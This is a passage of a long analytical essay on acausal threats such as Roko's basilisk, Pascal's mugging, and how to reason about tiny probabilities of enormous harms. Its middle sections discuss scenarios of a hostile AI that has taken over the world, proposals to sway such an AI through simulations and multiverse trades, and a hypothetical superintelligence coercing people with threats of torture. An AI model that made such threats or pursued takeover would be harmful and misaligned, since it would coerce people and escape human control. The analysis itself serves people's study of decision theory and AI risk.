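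Solomonoff induction also gives some claims extremely low probabilities. A hypothesis whose program needs 80 more bits than a rival's starts more than 10^24 times less likely. Eighty bits is only ten characters of ordinary computer text, and a full description of one particular superintelligence would be far longer. But the person fears any mind that would punish them, not just one exactly specified mind, and the probabilities of all those minds add up. Similarly, each order of the deck that begins with an ace has a probability of one in 8 × 10^67, but the chance that a shuffled deck begins with an ace is one in 13.

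There is also a limit on how many claims a floor can cover. If only one of a set of claims can be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 10^24 of them can have a probability of one in 10^24 or more. For example, a predictor might punish everyone who hasn't written down the one secret 25-digit string it accepts. There are 10^25 possible strings, and each makes a different threat, so at least 90% of the threats must have a probability below one in 10^24. Choosing a lower floor doesn't solve the problem, because anyone can make the string longer.

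This objection doesn't rule out a weaker floor that gets lower as the threat becomes more specific. Suppose someone can't justify a credence below one in a billion that a predictor will demand some string of 25 digits. If they have no reason to favour any string, they should divide that credence equally, which gives one in 10^34 for each. They can then justify a very small credence in each specific threat without justifying a very small credence that the predictor will make any threat of this kind.

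The threat that frightens people on LessWrong is general: some future predictor will punish them for not helping. The counting objection doesn't show that this is improbable. To justify a credence below one in 10^24, a person would have to explain why the threat would be almost as unlikely even if the usual arguments against it were wrong.

### The estimates in the LessWrong thread

In the thread, the questioner gave figures of one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the sceptical user gave one in 10 billion. Another user started from 10^100 possible minds and thought even that was far too few.

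The questioner was estimating how much a person's response would change the risk. It is less clear what the sceptical user was estimating. They were answering the questioner's figure, but supported their own by listing things that would have to happen for there to be any punishment at all. If one in 10 billion is the whole risk, complying can't reduce it by more than that. The user also said that what they did in life changed their own chance of being resurrected and tortured only by "epsilon", meaning a negligible amount.

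The list had five conditions. The person's brain state has to survive, and a future being has to think the person worth simulating. That being has to be angry enough at the person to choose torture, and its way of making decisions has to include anger or some other motive that serves no goal. Finally, no other powerful being stops it in order to put the resources to better use.

The user didn't give the conditions separate probabilities, but one in 100 for each would produce exactly one in 10 billion. To reach one in 10^24, each condition would need a probability of about one in 63,000.

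The result depends heavily on which conditions are on the list. The questioner said that the predictor wouldn't have to be angry, and that a simulation only had to be good enough for the person inside it not to notice. Leaving out the two conditions about anger, and keeping one in 100 for each of the others, gives one in a million. Leaving out the surviving brain state as well gives one in 10,000. Multiplying all five together also makes the total too low if the conditions overlap, as the two about anger do, because a being that tortures people out of anger must have anger among its motives.

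The sceptical user suspected that anyone who thought the risk was significant had let their probabilities add up to more than one. That would be a fair criticism of someone who gave a 1% chance to each of 200 mutually exclusive futures. But probabilities can add up to one in many different ways, so requiring that they do doesn't determine how small any particular one should be.

The user who mentioned 10^100 was answering a different question, about trade with distant minds. They argued that a person has no information about which distant minds might want to trade with them, so would have to consider every mind they could conceive of, and that the distant minds would be in the same position. With 10^100 possibilities on each side, or more realistically 10^(10^20), they thought the expected gain from dealing with any of them was too close to zero to be worth an attojoule (a billionth of a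 billionth of a joule) of thought.

This is an estimate of how small a fraction of all conceivable minds one person is, if neither side knows anything about the other and every mind gets equal weight. The questioner thought equal weights were too simple, and pointed out that the superintelligence they feared would probably be on the same planet. Such information makes a great difference, because picking out one possibility from 10^100 takes about 332 bits, which fit in 42 characters of computer text. English is predictable, so real sentences carry less information per character, but a few long forum posts would still be more than enough.

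The third user replied that if information can reach the superintelligence in this way, nobody should call the case acausal. They may be right about the word, but the correction would do little to reassure someone who is afraid of being tortured. The figure of 10^100 might make sense for a mind in another universe that has no record of the person, but it doesn't apply to a predictor on Earth that can read what the person wrote.

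Another user argued that humans know too little about superintelligences to predict anything about their threats. The questioner compared this with Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. People can't predict its exact moves, but they can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. The other user answered that people have a good theory of chess and much experience with it, but have neither for acausal trade. This lack of theory and experience is a good reason to distrust both the questioner's prediction and anyone who is sure that the probability is below one in 10^24.

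The questioner's lower figure and the sceptical user's best guess for the same scenario differ by a factor of 10 million, far more than the sceptical user's margin of error of a factor of 100 either way. None of these estimates rests on data, and the questioner said such probabilities were very hard to estimate.

An outsider who reads the thread has to allow that any of these people might be right. Suppose she thinks there is only a one in a million chance that the questioner is right, and that if so, the risk is one in 1,000. Her own estimate of the risk must then be at least one in a billion. To get below one in 10^24, she would need to put the chance that the questioner is right below one in 10^21. It's hard to see how she could be that sure about a subject on which intelligent people have often changed their minds.

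### When an AI has to estimate humanity's chances

A very small probability can be bad for humans. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a reply to Soares's dialogue, Matolcsi (2024) proposed that humans could influence a hostile AI by simulating it. Suppose humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and comes to control a large part of the universe. Humanity could then run many simulations of worlds in which a hostile AI has just taken over. If the simulated AI commits to leaving the humans on Earth alone, without first trying to find out whether it is in a simulation, it receives ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, it receives at most a server to run on.

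A real hostile AI in a world where humanity has failed wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spared the humans, it would lose one planet in a real world or gain ten in a simulated one. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare them if the chance that it is in a simulation is more than one in 11. Matolcsi thought that successful humans could raise this chance by running more simulations. He didn't regret making the AI an offer, but he was anxious not to threaten it, and he wanted every simulated AI to be glad it had existed.

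The offer is worth something to the AI only if humans succeed often enough to provide the reward. The punishment case is the reverse, because there the predictor bluffs when the probability of dependence is tiny. If the AI's own probabilities had a lower limit, it would be more willing to carry out a threat on a remote chance that the threat had mattered, but also more willing to give up a planet on a remote chance that somebody would reward it.

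Soares had already discussed a quantum version of this idea in the comments on his dialogue. According to the many-worlds interpretation, when a quantum event has two possible outcomes, both happen, in different branches of reality. Humans in the branches where things go well might offer AIs resources in exchange for sparing humans in the branches where things go badly. Soares didn't think they would have enough to offer. If success requires 75 even-odds quantum events to all go humanity's way, humanity succeeds in only one branch in 2^75, or about 2.6 in 10^23. He thought the survivors would then struggle to secure even a single star for humans in the other branches, even if they traded all the matter they had.

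The calculation is rough. If a star system is 10^-24 of the resources in the reachable universe, as in his dialogue, the survivors could give up about 26 star systems. With 80 events instead of 75, they could give up less than one.

Matolcsi asked only for a planet, but granting it might make the AI lose more than a star's worth of resources. If the AI had to be careful not to harm humans while it built its first factories, its expansion into space might be delayed by a year. He estimated that this delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of everything it could reach. To make up a loss that large, humanity would have to succeed in at least about one branch in 100 million. So here too, nobody can tell whether a probability is small enough without first working out the losses involved.

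### A 20% chance and 20% of the branches

Soares said that someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of success doesn't have to think that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches. He didn't mean that people should put the chance of success at 2.6 in 10^23.

Suppose a friend hands you a coin and tells you it has either two heads or two tails. Before you look, your credence that it will land heads should be 50%, even though it will land heads in either all of the branches or none of them.

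Soares suspected that humanity makes superintelligence safe either in nearly every branch, because the task is easy enough for a muddled civilisation to manage, or in hardly any, because it is far too difficult. Someone who gives the first possibility 20% and the second 80% has a credence of about 20% in success. That credence hardly changes if the fraction of successful branches in the second case falls from one in a million to 2.6 in 10^23.

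A hostile AI that has taken over is better informed because it can examine the world it has conquered and work out how close the humans came to stopping it. It might conclude that they succeeded in only 2.6 branches in 10^23, but the humans could still have been right to give themselves a 20% chance beforehand.

For the same reason, the objective chance of punishment could be far below any reasonable credence. A predictor that cares only about results might punish a particular firm refuser in almost no branches if Soares is right about dependence, but in most branches if he is wrong. A person who doesn't know whether he is right can't simply adopt the smaller fraction as their credence.

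### How sure was Soares?

Matolcsi understood the distinction but didn't believe that the fraction of successful branches was so small, even if the outcome was mostly settled by now. He also saw no reason to count branches only from the present. A civilisation that had split off 200 years ago could make the AI the same offer, and much more could have gone differently in that time.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he gave examples of events that could still change the outcome. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the development of computer chips. The president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and allow the experiments there. A probability of one in 2^75 would mean almost no possible accident, or combination of accidents, could save humanity.

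He and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, also thought the number was hard to reconcile with Soares's career in AI safety. Soares's own birth depended on chance, since a slightly different conception would have produced a sibling instead. If chance events over the past 50 years could change humanity's prospects by no more than one in 2^75, Soares's life's work couldn't make a bigger difference either, and he would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence made an AI takeover less likely by one in 10 billion. If so, one quantum event at the right moment could have changed the odds by nearly four trillion times as much as one in 2^75.

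Greenblatt admitted his argument was messy because it averaged over worlds where Soares's work would help and worlds where it wouldn't, a distinction Soares had already drawn. One more researcher might be very useful if the problem is nearly within reach and almost useless if it isn't. Soares replied that he works on AI safety because of the worlds where his choices matter, whether or not he turns out to live in one.

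He also conceded part of the point. Starting from 50 years ago, he thought 75 quantum events would very probably be enough to save a doomed world, because they could change who was born. Starting from today, he guessed that they wouldn't be enough, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. He explained that one in 2^75 was roughly the point at which the survivors would no longer have enough resources for a star, and had never been an estimate of humanity's chances. Among branches that separated so late that the same people were still alive in them, he thought the fraction in which humanity survived was probably much smaller.

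Another of Soares's reasons for expecting no rescue depended on an even smaller number. The survivors would not know which lost civilisations had really existed in other branches and which were only possible, so they would waste most of their payments on civilisations that had never existed. He thought they could easily have 1,000 bits of uncertainty, which would make each payment worth about one part in 10^301 of its full value. He called this "a super reasonable guess".

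Matolcsi then offered him a bet, to be settled by a panel of judges. While they were working out the terms in private, he convinced Soares that the guess was wrong. The survivors could wait until a real alien species in their own part of the universe was about to build a hostile AI, and use that one, rather than guess which civilisations had existed. Soares announced that one of his arguments had been "straightforwardly incorrect". He still expected humanity's fate to depend largely on what aliens happened to want, but he no longer thought that the share of aliens who would keep such a bargain was vanishingly small.

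A single conversation overturned an estimate hundreds of orders of magnitude below one in 10^24. Soares had called the estimate a guess, and a superintelligence might check its reasoning far more thoroughly before relying on such a number. But a human who wants to rely on one has to allow for mistakes like this, including mistakes in the correction. Another commenter read Soares's concession and still thought Matolcsi's argument looked wrong.

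## Do opposite threats cancel each other out?

A person may be unable to justify a credence below one in 10^24 that a predictor will punish them, and still have no reason to comply, because what matters is how much complying would change the risk. By the rule for the homeowner, it is worth its cost only if

(P(punished | refuse) − P(punished | comply)) × stakes > 1.

Suppose the risk of punishment is about one in a million whether someone complies or refuses, but is higher by one in 10^24 after refusing. Someone who considered only the risk after refusing would comply if the punishment were more than a million times as bad as complying. The difference between the risks justifies complying only if the punishment is more than 10^24 times as bad. Now suppose a second person faces a risk of one in a trillion after refusing and none after complying. This person's risk after refusing is a million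 times smaller than the first person's, but complying reduces it by a trillion times as much.

The two risks could be nearly equal if most of the danger has nothing to do with the person's choice. A commenter on one of the questioner's posts pointed out that a hostile AI might torture people simply because it was powerful and cruel. That possibility adds the same amount to both risks and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it isn't a reason to comply, though it may be a good reason to be afraid.

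The difference can also be negative, because complying might make punishment more likely. Some people think this happens often enough to make the threat irrelevant. For every being that would punish refusal, they say, there could be another that would punish compliance.

### The many-muggers reply

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends a version of this idea by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal first tries to protect himself by setting the probability that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss at 1 / (10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)), so that every promise, however large, is worth less than a millionth of a day to him. He also guesses that the mugger has a one in 2^*x* chance of promising exactly *x* days.

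The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever he would promise *x* days, 2^*x* others like him will silently promise the same. The extra muggers exactly offset the fall in the probability Pascal assigns to larger promises. Every possible promise of 1,000 days or more adds at least half a millionth of a day to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible promises, so the total is infinite. It remains infinite even if Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is absurd. He could choose a formula that makes the probabilities fall faster, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

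A stranger rescues Pascal by asking what might happen if he declines. One of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. Pascal thinks this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger had drawn his attention to the remote possibilities of accepting, and Pascal had overlooked those of declining.

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal may ignore a possibility if he can match it with an equally likely and equally valuable one that could follow from the opposite choice. They don't think improbability alone is enough. For example, if he hands over his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, but he has no reason to think it less likely to fly into his own sink if he keeps it.

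Sometimes a small chance of harm has no equal chance of benefit to cancel it. A short drive emits greenhouse gases, which have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so a driver should take the difference into account. The mugger also observes that he is very unlikely to knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second, and asks whether Pascal will ignore that too. Pascal takes several steps back. Moving away makes the blow less likely at every one of those moments, and no opposite effect offsets that reduction.

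The mugger's promise might make a reward for paying more likely than a reward for refusing, since, as a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* argued, people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan reply that someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need to rob people in alleys. If a man without magic powers is 1,000 times as likely to attempt this mugging as a man with them, the attempt should make Pascal's credence in the powers about 1,000 times lower. But that lowers the chance of any reward from this mugger, whether Pascal pays or refuses, and doesn't show that the two chances are equal.

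A future predictor has made no promise to anyone, so if refusing it is more dangerous than complying, the reason must be the goals such an AI would probably have.

### Rival AIs

Several people in the LessWrong thread suggested rivals to the basilisk. One imagined two AIs that hate each other, where AI B tortures anyone who helped to create AI A. Another asked the questioner why they weren't equally afraid of an AI that punishes people for wasting time on such ideas, or hopeful about one that rewards them with unlimited free ice cream. The same person thought a mugger was less likely to keep his promise than to be scandalised that the victim had paid and come back to shoot them. Someone else argued that there were too many possible threateners to obey, since obeying one means ignoring all those who demand something different at the same moment.

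That last argument is incomplete. Suppose a gambler at one table wins a lottery ticket by choosing 1 and nothing by choosing 0. The other tables in the room give the gambler no reason to choose 0, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. Similarly, a person who can't obey every threatener might still be safer obeying one. Obeying is pointless only if it raises the risk from the others by at least as much as it lowers the risk from that one.

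Imagining a kind AI for every cruel one, as another user did, does not cancel the threat either. An AI that rewarded people for helping to create it would give them another reason to help. To offset the threat, it would have to reward them for refusing to help.

AI B does offset it, because B punishes exactly what A demands. Let *a* be the probability that A will exist and punish people who didn't help it, and *b* the probability that B will exist and punish people who did help A. If these are the only dangers, the difference in the probability of punishment between refusing and complying is *a* − *b*. Yudkowsky's argument for bluffing applies to B as well as to A, so it lowers both probabilities without making them equal.

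### An AI that wants to exist

The questioner didn't think opposite threats were equally likely. In their view, a god who punishes believers is as easy to imagine as one who punishes unbelievers, but an AI that wants to exist is much more likely than one that doesn't, because existing helps with almost any goal. The questioner also expected people to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody expects a magician from the Seventh Dimension to appear.

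The questioner also thought the basilisk's fame might make it a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. For instance, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Far more people have heard of the basilisk than of an AI that punishes its helpers, so more people might respond to its threat.

The questioner's point about wanting to exist is right, but it applies to both A and B. B would punish people for helping its competitor because B wants to exist. The argument makes an AI that hates its own existence unlikely, but the rival in the thread doesn't hate its own existence.

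A threat's fame is a better argument for an asymmetry. A threat that nobody has thought of can't influence anybody, so B would gain nothing by meaning it. Unlike Pascal's attention, which doesn't give the mugger magic powers, people's attention to a threat could affect a predictor's reasons for carrying it out. But a famous threat frightens people just as much if the predictor is bluffing. The user who proposed the two AIs added that what stands out to largely clueless humans would have very little effect on which AI came to exist. The questioner accepted this, but thought it might still affect what the AI chose to do.

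The same user argued that making one superintelligence more likely makes another less likely. The questioner answered that a slightly different superintelligence might regard itself as the same one, just as a person who loses a brain cell does. The user replied that an AI would then have no reason to threaten someone who could alter it only slightly. The questioner repeated that tiny changes would matter to the AI. The user answered that they would then also matter to whichever AI became less likely as a result, and remarked that the discussion was going in circles.

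The user was right that the same sensitivity to small changes could motivate both AIs, but the two threats needn't be equally strong. If someone's help raises A's chance of existing by one in a billion, and 1,000 rivals share the loss equally, each loses one in a trillion. Each rival then has a thousandth of A's incentive, which might not be enough to make punishment worthwhile for any of them. And if there would have been no superintelligence without the help, no rival has lost anything.

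The questioner also suspected that AIs without human values would cooperate and make the same threat. The other user expected these AIs to differ from one another as much as they differed from AIs that cared about people, and thought the AIs that cared might be the largest single group. This user also thought giving in could backfire, because an AI that saw people yield to one threat would have more reason to make its own.

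A more practical difficulty is that someone determined to obey might not know how. When asked what the superintelligence would want people to do, the questioner said only that it would want whatever made its existence more likely. A donation to one AI company could alarm a competitor into working faster or a government into stopping both. If a person thinks an action has a 51% chance of helping A and a 49% chance of helping B by the same amount, the expected advantage to A is only 2% of what it would be if they were sure it would help A.

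### How closely must the risks match?

A reduction to 2% is much less than the argument needs. Suppose *a* is one in a million. If *b* is 90% as large, the difference is one in 10 million. If *b* is 99% as large, the difference is one in 100 million. For the difference to fall to one in 10^24, *a* and *b* would have to agree to one part in 10^18, but nobody can estimate the danger from an imaginary AI to even one part in ten. Rough cancellation might make the difference 10 or 100 times smaller than the original risk, but only an actual symmetry could make it a billion billion times smaller.

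Some cases seem symmetrical. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* noted that if the world is a simulation, typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause an almost infinite number of deaths outside it. It could just as easily prevent them, so nobody needs to avoid typing those letters. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them.

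Williamson (2018) argues in *Justifying the principle of indifference* that following the principle minimises a person's worst-case expected loss, or expected inaccuracy. Suppose someone has no evidence about which of two claims is true, and inaccuracy is the square of the distance between their credence and the truth. A credence of 50% in each claim scores 0.25 whichever is true. A credence of 90% in one claim scores 0.01 if that claim is true, but 0.81 if it is false.

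Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would find typing the letters exactly as likely to kill people as to save them. These are two different hypotheses, and he asked what would happen if an AI calculated their probabilities without trying to make them equal. Under Solomonoff induction, if one hypothesis's program were a single bit longer than the other's, the difference between their probabilities would be as large as the smaller probability. Which program was longer could depend on the programming language. Another commenter asked how a calculation with no data could favour either side. Solomonoff induction can do so because it assigns starting probabilities before any data arrive.

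Indifference may be the wrong response to the basilisk even if it is the right response to QWERTYUIOP. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves divides cases where people can't foresee an act's consequences into simple and complex ones, and she defends reasoning from indifference in the simple ones. In one simple case, a couple's child might grow up to be a tyrant if conceived on Monday, but so might a child conceived on Tuesday, and the couple has no reason to favour either day. In a complex case, there are reasons on both sides that are too different to match up one by one.

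The basilisk is a complex case. Its fame, the number of its rivals and the unpredictable effects of helping an AI project all affect how the risks of helping and refusing compare, and no two of these factors are symmetrical. If someone applies indifference anyway, the answer depends on how they list the possibilities. If the list is A and some other AI that would punish A's helpers, each gets 50% and the threats cancel. If the list is A, B and C, and both B and C would punish A's helpers, each gets a third, and helping A is twice as dangerous as refusing. The evidence doesn't favour either list.

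### When ignorance gives no number

A person in this position might decide that no single number describes what they know. Some philosophers would then allow them imprecise credences, which means having a set of probabilities for each claim, all of which they consider compatible with the evidence. Their probability of being punished might range from zero to one in a million if they refuse, and over the same range if they comply. The difference between the two probabilities could then be anything from minus one in a million to plus one in a million.

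That is not the same as a difference of zero. If the risks were exactly equal, refusing would be better because it saves a dollar. But if the punishment is as bad as losing a billion dollars and complying costs a dollar, complying could be anywhere from $1,001 worse than refusing to $999 better, a range the dollar hardly changes.

What the person should do depends on the rule they use:

| Rule | What it recommends in this example |
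|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if another is better under every credence in the set | Either choice is allowed |
| Maximin: choose the option with the best worst-case expected value | Refuse, because the worst expected loss is $1,000, against $1,001 for complying |
| Minimax regret: choose the option that could fall least far short of the alternative | Refuse, because it falls short by at most $999, against $1,001 for complying |

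The last two rules favour refusing only because the upper limits are the same. If the questioner persuades this person that the risk after refusing could be as high as two in a million, the worst expected loss from refusing rises to $2,000, and both rules switch to complying. The argument about asymmetry then becomes an argument about the limits of a range, and nobody has better evidence for those limits than for a single probability.

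Critics of imprecise credences object that maximin and minimax regret can lead to a series of choices that no single set of probabilities would justify. Defenders answer that the objection doesn't tell anyone which probabilities to adopt. Maximality permits the threatened person to refuse without showing that the opposite threats cancel, but it also permits someone with the same credences to comply.

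## If the probability is tiny but not zero, does a large enough threat still win?

Suppose someone does settle on a single number and concludes that complying would lower the chance of punishment by one in 10^24. By the homeowner's rule, they should still comply if the punishment is more than 10^24 times as bad as complying. If complying costs a dollar and an hour of torture is as bad as losing a million dollars, the torture would have to last more than 10^18 hours, or about 114 trillion years. That is more than 8,000 times the present age of the universe, but someone can threaten 200 trillion years of torture as easily as 50 trillion.

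A smaller probability only raises the stakes at which the person should comply. At one in 10^40, they should still comply once the stakes pass 10^40. To protect them from a mugger who can name any harm, the probability has to fall at least as fast as the harm grows.

In the table below, a person first faces stakes of 10^24 and thinks complying would reduce the risk by one in 10^25. The product is 0.1, so they refuse. The mugger then threatens a harm a million times worse.

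| How the person's number responds | Their number at stakes of 10^30 | Number × stakes | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10^-25 | 100,000 | Comply |
| It falls tenfold each time the harm grows a hundredfold | 10^-28 | 100 | Comply |
| It falls tenfold each time the harm grows tenfold | 10^-31 | 0.1 | Refuse |
| It falls a hundredfold each time the harm grows tenfold | 10^-37 | 10^-7 | Refuse |

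If the probability falls exactly as fast as the harm grows, the product of the two stays at 0.1 however large the threat. But if the product had started at 10, it would have stayed at 10, and the person should have complied with every version of the threat. A proportional fall in probability therefore stops a mugger from winning by naming a bigger number, but it doesn't show that the person was right to refuse in the first place.

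### Any threshold, or any threat?

The claim that a capable predictor can make the probability arbitrarily small could mean that for any threshold, some predictor is capable enough to get below it. It could also mean that for one particular predictor, the probability falls as fast as the threatened punishment gets worse. The first is like saying that for any debt there could be a bank rich enough to pay it, and the second is like saying that one bank could pay any debt.

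Soares's reply supports at most the first claim. If one predictor can get the probability below one in 10^24, another with better records might get it down to one in 10^40. But a frightened person faces whichever predictor will actually exist, and its records and computing power will be limited. It can lower the probability only to some minimum above zero, and a large enough threat will outweigh a probability that small.

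Only the second claim would answer Pascal's mugging, and it would have to be true of the person's own credence, not just the predictor's.

### Does a longer punishment cost the predictor too much?

The break-even model gives the second claim some support, because the predictor needs a higher probability of dependence to justify a longer punishment. With the invented gain from the earlier example, a predictor that put this probability at one in 10^24 should never carry out a punishment longer than 10 years if simulating a brain takes as much computation as Bostrom's higher estimate. The limit is 10,000 years at his lower estimate. If the mugger were speaking for this predictor, his threat of trillions of years would be a bluff, and the chance of such a punishment would fall to zero.

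If the predictor put the probability of dependence at one in a billion, the limit would be between 10^16 and 10^19 years, so the threat would still be frightening. Even a predictor that liked hurting people would eventually run out of resources. If the one in the example used its single planetary computer for a billion years to punish one person, the punishment could last at most 10^37 years. With an hour of torture valued at a million dollars and compliance at one dollar, the punishment would be at most about 10^47 times as bad as complying. Someone who put the threat's probability below one in 10^47 could therefore refuse anything this predictor threatened.

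However, the computing a punishment requires depends on how long it lasts, and perhaps very little on how much it hurts. Nobody knows how bad a superintelligence could make an hour for a mind it had altered for that purpose. If there is no limit to how bad it could be, the predictor could make a punishment worse without using more computing.

The limits also depend on physics. Bostrom's estimate for a planetary computer assumes known physical laws, but Yudkowsky's mugger claims to come from outside them. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* answered that nobody has such powers and that no machine can simulate even one person. That may well be right, but the commenter can't be certain enough to put the chance of a mistake below one in 3^^^^3.

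Suppose a person gives one chance in a billion that the predictor will have unlimited computing power, and one in 10^24 that a predictor with unlimited power would punish them for refusing but not for complying. The combined probability is one in 10^33. It doesn't shrink as the punishment gets longer, because a predictor with unlimited power gives up nothing by punishing for longer. A threat with stakes of 10^34 is then enough to win. The predictor's need to save computing power would protect the person completely only if the size of the threats alone made them more and more certain that physics limits computing power.

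### Large numbers have short names

Solomonoff induction makes some probabilities extremely small, but a larger harm lowers the probability only if it takes longer to describe. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) shows where these small probabilities stop offsetting the size of the stakes. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. One can reply that a full description of the mugger, including the laws of his universe and his reasons for making the offer, would take more than 332 bits. The starting probability is then less than one in 10^100, so the expected value of the offer is less than one life.

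If the mugger offers a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol zeros, the description would have to be about a googol bits long for the probability penalty to outweigh it. But a few words are enough to describe that number. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the description, while a short description can specify a number that results from exponentiating twice or many more times.

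Yudkowsky therefore thought that Bostrom's version of the story, with its 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days of happiness, missed the difficulty. He was willing to give less than one chance in 10^18 that a random person in the street has magic powers. He also thought that ordinary hypotheses about a universe the size of the observable one, which contains about 10^80 atoms, don't cause the problem.

If known physics limits the stakes to 10^47, a penalty of 157 bits would outweigh the worst possible threat. A single, exactly specified superintelligence would surely get a larger penalty than that, but nobody can say whether the whole group of minds that might punish the person would get one.

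An agent that takes every hypothesis seriously has a bigger problem than losing five dollars. To find the expected value of any action, it has to add up the contributions of more and more complicated hypotheses. If the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the later contributions are bigger than the earlier ones, and the sum never settles on a value.

In his original post, Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses for the computing time and memory they need as well as for their length. This would solve the mugging problem, because the mugger's story needs an immense computer. It would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computing than real galaxies.

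### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing a threat's probability according to how many people it would supposedly affect. In a population of *X* people, only a few can decide what happens to all the others. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore think the chance of being one of them is roughly a few in *X*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. If the mugger multiplies the number of victims by a trillion, the probability falls by a factor of a trillion, which is enough to cancel the increase.

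Starting with a probability that small might leave a person unable to learn from evidence. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to reveal himself at a giant keyboard. The man he is asking for five dollars, whom Yudkowsky calls Pascal's Muggle, still refuses. His initial probability was about one in a googolplex, and he would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome it. His eyes supply perhaps a million bits a second, or 3 × 10^15 in a century. A few days later he rejects a colleague's simple and well-supported equations for dark energy. If they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today more influence than he can believe.

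In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern raises a more everyday version of the objection. If the chance of affecting *X* people is one in *X*, then because so many future people would benefit from action on global warming, the chance that humanity can do anything about it is one in hundreds of billions or less, which seems far too pessimistic.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to this. The leverage penalty applies before a person looks at the evidence, and evidence can overcome a penalty for numbers of this size. He supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. The penalty for being one of them is a factor of about 10^68, or 226 bits, and a person who looks around the room gets far more than 226 bits of evidence that they live on Earth. This answer doesn't work for a googolplex, because the penalty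 would be too large for such evidence to overcome.

He also noticed that the Muggle might behave more sensibly than he talks. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, seeing it raises the probability that he is from one in *X* to a billion in *X*. Multiplied by *X* lives, this comes to a billion lives, so the Muggle should hand over his five dollars even while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. The amount he will pay is proportional to the strength of the evidence and doesn't depend on the size of *X*. Yudkowsky found this reasoning a little too clever. If the sky opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake. But he would have to see it happen, and a mugger couldn't get the money by asking him to imagine it. Someone who has only imagined a predictor also lacks that kind of evidence.

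The leverage penalty isn't enough alone. If the probability is exactly one in *X* and *X* lives are at stake, paying five dollars saves one life on average, so it is still well worth paying. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, which also lets the sums converge. He expected other people to find holes in the proposal and called the problem "wide-open".

One gap in the leverage penalty is that it concerns power over other people, whereas the frightened person expects to be the one the predictor tortures. In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the philosopher Petra Kosonen points out that it isn't very surprising for someone to have a great deal of control over their own future. Yudkowsky suggests that the argument could count events instead of people. In a life that ended with 10^34 years of punishment, almost every moment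 would be punishment, so someone still deciding whether to comply might have reason to doubt that such a life is theirs. But this treats the present moment as a random draw from a person's whole life, which is controversial.

### Should credence fall in proportion?

Gwern calls a credence sublinear if it falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, linear if it falls at the same rate, and superlinear if it falls faster. A big enough promise will persuade someone whose credence is sublinear, but not someone whose credence is linear or superlinear. Gwern prefers the linear one.

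Suppose a mugger who wants $20 asks for one cent instead, promises a correspondingly smaller reward, and says he will ask another 1,999 times. Someone with a superlinear credence might refuse to pay $20 all at once but find each small promise believable enough to be worth a cent, and so end up paying the full $20. Someone with a linear credence would give the same answer either way.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because the two offers differ. A person who has paid ten cents and received nothing has learned something about the mugger and can keep the other $19.90. Large promises can also be much less believable than small ones. Bostrom's Pascal was right to think it disproportionately unlikely that a man in an alley had 20,000 livres. Gwern also has doubts, and finds it "kind of strange" that a person with a linear credence expects the same gain from every deal, however large.

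Why should either kind of credence fall so reliably? *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends "dogmatism", which means being extremely confident that anyone making such claims is lying or mistaken. The post takes refusing the mugger to be obviously rational, and dogmatism to be the most promising way to justify refusing. But if a credence is supposed to describe what a person knows, choosing it because it leads to the right decision is backwards. The post also concedes that dogmatism leaves some long shots worth taking, and that evidence could make a large effect credible again.

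### A limit on how bad things can be

Another response limits the stakes rather than the probabilities. If utility is bounded, there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Suppose the worst possible outcome is 10^24 times as bad as handing over a dollar. Then a person who assigns each threat a probability of one in 10^24 or lower can refuse them all, and Soares's figure would be low enough.

A bound protects a person from every threat only if it is low enough for the probability they assign. If the probability is one in a million, the bound can be no higher than a million dollars, and plenty of people would give up more than that to avoid a week of torture. If the bound is 10^30, someone who puts the probability at one in 10^24 should still comply when the stakes are 10^25. A human probably can't justify a credence as low as one in 10^24 that the general threat is real, so the bound would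 have to be lower than that figure suggests, unless complying makes little difference to the risk.

Decision theory strongly supports bounded utility. The usual case for maximising expected utility relies on a few axioms about preference, such as that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* should prefer *A* to *C*. According to Kosonen, the standard sets of axioms allow only bounded utilities.

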